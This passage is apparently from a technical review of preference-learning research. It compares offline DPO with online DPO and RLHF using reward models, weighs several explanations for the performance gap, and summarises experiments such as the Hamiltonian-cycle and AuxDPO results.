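They attribute the PPO wins reported by Xu and colleagues and by Ivison and colleagues to a good reward signal. Neither group measured whether its policy networks could represent the optimal policy. In Xu and colleagues' safety task, iterative DPO matched PPO's rate of safe responses with the same policy network, which suggests the training data mattered more than capacity.

### The same loss, with labels from a reward model

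Swamy and colleagues designed their experiments to keep almost everything constant across the two methods. They trained Pythia models on TL;DR summaries and used DPO's loss for both. In their online DPO, a learned reward model labels the new responses, so it represents two-stage RLHF, not the online DPO with true labels that Shi and colleagues analyze. The reward model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy, trained on the same pairs, and had one additional layer. For each prompt, the policy wrote 25 summaries, and the two that the reward model scored highest and lowest became a new pair.

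Online DPO clearly beat offline DPO, with GPT-4o as the judge. In a test that varied the amount of preference data, it led by 10 to 12 points. More training didn't explain the lead, since online DPO still won when both methods took the same number of gradient steps. A round of online DPO also improved models that had already been trained with offline DPO, without any new human labels.

Shi and colleagues cite two figures from Swamy and colleagues' paper, one as evidence that a policy needs a larger network and the other as evidence that online DPO adds little when the policy is too weak. The figures with those numbers both show online DPO improving on offline DPO, and neither tests model size, though the numbering may have changed between versions. The second claim is also about online DPO with true labels, which Swamy and colleagues did not use.

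### Six explanations for the gap

Swamy and colleagues first consider the explanation that responses from the current model are inherently more useful. They repeat their argument that such responses add no human judgments, and point out that a developer could in principle compute the best policy for a reward model without sampling from the policy. This does not explain why the same responses helped much less after heavy shuffling in Tang and colleagues' experiments.

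Another possible explanation, suggested by coverage theory, is that offline DPO fails to keep the model close to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues offer evidence against this. Adding an online KL penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, SimPO performs well with no reference model, and they used the same regularizer for both methods. The shared regularizer is weaker evidence than it seems, because it restrains different behaviour when the pairs come from the current model.

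Online training might also pose an easier optimization problem. Even with the same loss and optimizer, redundant examples can make a solution easier to find, just as extra filled-in squares make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the online training set by adding prompts from the supervised fine-tuning data. The win rate barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that more redundant examples help, although the original online set may already have contained enough of them.

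A fourth explanation is that reward models can use varied data better than policies can. The researchers built a narrower dataset in which every response came from the fine-tuned model and GPT-4o chose the winners. Online DPO still improved the offline DPO model, so the gap doesn't require varied data.

The fifth explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. Swamy and colleagues compared a standard reward model with two that used a policy's log-probabilities as the reward, one without a reference model and one trained with ordinary DPO. On held-out human preferences, the standard model was the most accurate and the DPO model was the least accurate. They then used each model to pick the best of n responses from the fine-tuned and DPO-trained policies. As n grew, the win rates came to follow the same order.

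These tests support the claim that standard reward models generalize better. The researchers consider this claim incomplete because it doesn't explain why the standard reward model was already more accurate on familiar data. Their evidence is therefore stronger against some of the five explanations than others.

One hypothesis for why a separate reward model helps is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. Under this hypothesis, training finds a simple reward model, and reinforcement learning then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while offline DPO searches all policies. The reward model and the policy are almost the same size, so the advantage can't come from a difference in the number of parameters. The hypothesis therefore also assumes that training large networks favours simple functions, and so needs fewer examples to learn them.

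The main evidence that summaries are simple to judge comes from another best-of-n test. Reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at selecting summaries as reward models of the policy's size, and much larger ones were no better. The hypothesis implies this result, but noisy or scarce labels could also produce it if they limited reward models of every size equally.

### Two cases in which the gap nearly disappeared

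Swamy and colleagues also tested the prediction that online training should lose its advantage on tasks where judging is about as hard as writing. They first shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves little to plan. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs and judged the results. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about one percentage point.

In the other test, the true reward was ROUGE-L, a measure of how much of a human-written summary appears, in order, in the model's summary. A reward model would need the human summary for each post to predict this score exactly, and a policy that had the summary could copy it. Online DPO gave no improvement, but a second epoch of offline DPO gave a slight one, so the offline model could still improve.

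These are the strongest results for the hypothesis, because the researchers derived the prediction before reporting the outcome. But other explanations predict them too. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a dataset of ordinary size covers a larger share of them, and coverage theory would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model had no access to the human summaries for new posts, so its scores may have been too inaccurate to help, regardless of how hard the summaries were to write.

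### Why language models make poor implicit reward models

Razin and colleagues offer a different explanation for the accuracy gap. They compare an ordinary, or explicit, reward model with the implicit reward that DPO trains, starting both from the same language model and using the same data and loss. The table gives the share of pairs each ranked correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

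| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New pairs of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | New pairs of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| | Math from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The explicit model does much better when the wording changes but the subject stays the same. It has no general advantage on a new subject, and after training on chat it ranks math and code responses less accurately than the implicit model. Shi and colleagues cite this comparison as support for their finite-data result. The first row supports it, but their theorem doesn't explain the reversal on math and code, and Razin and colleagues don't explain it either.

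Razin and colleagues analyze a single training step, holding the model's hidden vectors fixed. In an explicit reward model, the step raises the score of any response whose hidden vector is closer to the preferred response's than to the rejected one's. Hidden vectors largely capture meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually scores higher too. In an implicit reward model, the effect also depends on the exact tokens. Words that fit at the same point share a fixed total probability, so making one more likely can lower the score of a response that uses another. For one-token responses, they prove that the implicit model's accuracy on tokens missing from the training data stays at 50%, however long training lasts.

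They tested this mechanism by training models to prefer agreement to disagreement, with four wordings of each. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were right every time, while the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time because they had learned to strongly favour particular words.

### Judging without being able to generate

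Razin and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both found that implicit rewards are less accurate, but they disagree about why. Swamy and colleagues attribute it to the implicit reward having to represent a policy that can produce good responses, which is a more complex object. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can learn to judge responses without learning to produce correct ones. For an implicit reward to rank every correct response above every wrong one by a margin δ, the total probability of correct responses never has to rise by more than a factor of exp(δ/β). With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that started with a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly could learn to rank every correct response above every wrong one by that margin while its chance of producing a correct answer stayed below one in 40 million.

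Their experiment used Hamiltonian cycles, which are closed routes that visit every point of a network exactly once. Checking a route is easy, but finding one is thought to be hard in general. Implicit reward models based on Pythia-1B told correct routes from wrong ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models, even though the implicit models never produced a correct route. The difficulty of generation therefore can't explain every accuracy gap between the two kinds of reward model.

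The result doesn't rule out that the difficulty of generation helps explain why DPO produces worse policies than RLHF, because a model that recognizes correct routes but can't write one is still a poor policy. Razin and colleagues accept that this difficulty may contribute to the gap.

The experiment is also compatible with the value-function argument. If the reference model almost never completes a correct route, every early token has a value close to zero, so the policy has little to learn about these values. The value function is harder to learn when the reference model sometimes succeeds and some openings lead to success much more often than others.

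### Adding what the policy can't represent

Gopalan and colleagues attribute the problem to limited model capacity. Their one-parameter example, described earlier, shows that DPO can make a model worse than the reference model even with unlimited labels. Poor coverage can't explain this failure either, because the reference model gives all three responses equal probability. They point out that in the weak-policy example of Shi and colleagues, DPO only leaves the model unchanged, and that this depends on two responses having exactly the same reward.

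A proposed method called AuxDPO gives each response in the dataset an extra adjustable number and adds it to the implicit reward. These numbers account for the part of the reward that the policy can't represent. Without a constraint, they could account for the whole reward, so a penalty limits them to adjustments that would not change RLHF's solution near the reference model.

In the one-parameter example, the true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. With a large β, RLHF's best policy has implicit rewards of about −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding 2.5, 2.5 and 1 to these gives the true rewards, and the additions satisfy the constraint. AuxDPO can therefore fit every comparison while moving the policy in the right direction. This holds for any mix of comparisons that connects all three responses. The guarantee applies only when β is large enough to keep the policy near the reference model.

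Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions:

| Training data | Before training | DPO | IPO | DPO-Positive | AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 25.4 | 27.1 | 31.7 | 32.6 | 39.3 |
| MMLU-Pro questions | 25.4 | 46.6 | 47.2 | 48.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO led in both settings, but the experiment doesn't show that limited capacity was DPO's problem. AuxDPO adds a number for each response, which also lets the loss account for a mistaken label without changing the policy, so it might help by reducing overfitting. If limited capacity is the problem, AuxDPO should help small models more. Across three models, its lead over DPO was smallest for the largest model in three of four tests of ranking accuracy, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. The comparison didn't include RLHF, so it can't show whether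 AuxDPO performs as well as RLHF.

### What more data or a larger policy should change

If a separate reward model helps only because simple rewards are easier to learn, as Swamy and colleagues propose, its advantage should disappear with enough preference pairs. The same holds for the advantage described by the finite-data theorem. But if the policy can't represent the optimum, the advantage can persist however many pairs there are.

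When Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of their dataset, the lead of 10 to 12 points stayed roughly constant. They suggest that even the full dataset was far too small to determine the best policy, but a fixed limit on the policy's capacity would also keep the lead constant. In the GPT-2 experiments, the reward model's advantage was larger with fewer pairs, as the finite-data theorem implies. The two results don't contradict each other, because the GPT-2 experiments measured how well each network learned the preferences, while Swamy and colleagues measured summary quality.

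Tang and colleagues found that the gap narrowed slowly as the policy got larger. This is consistent with limited capacity, but also with limited data, because larger networks often learn more from the same number of examples.
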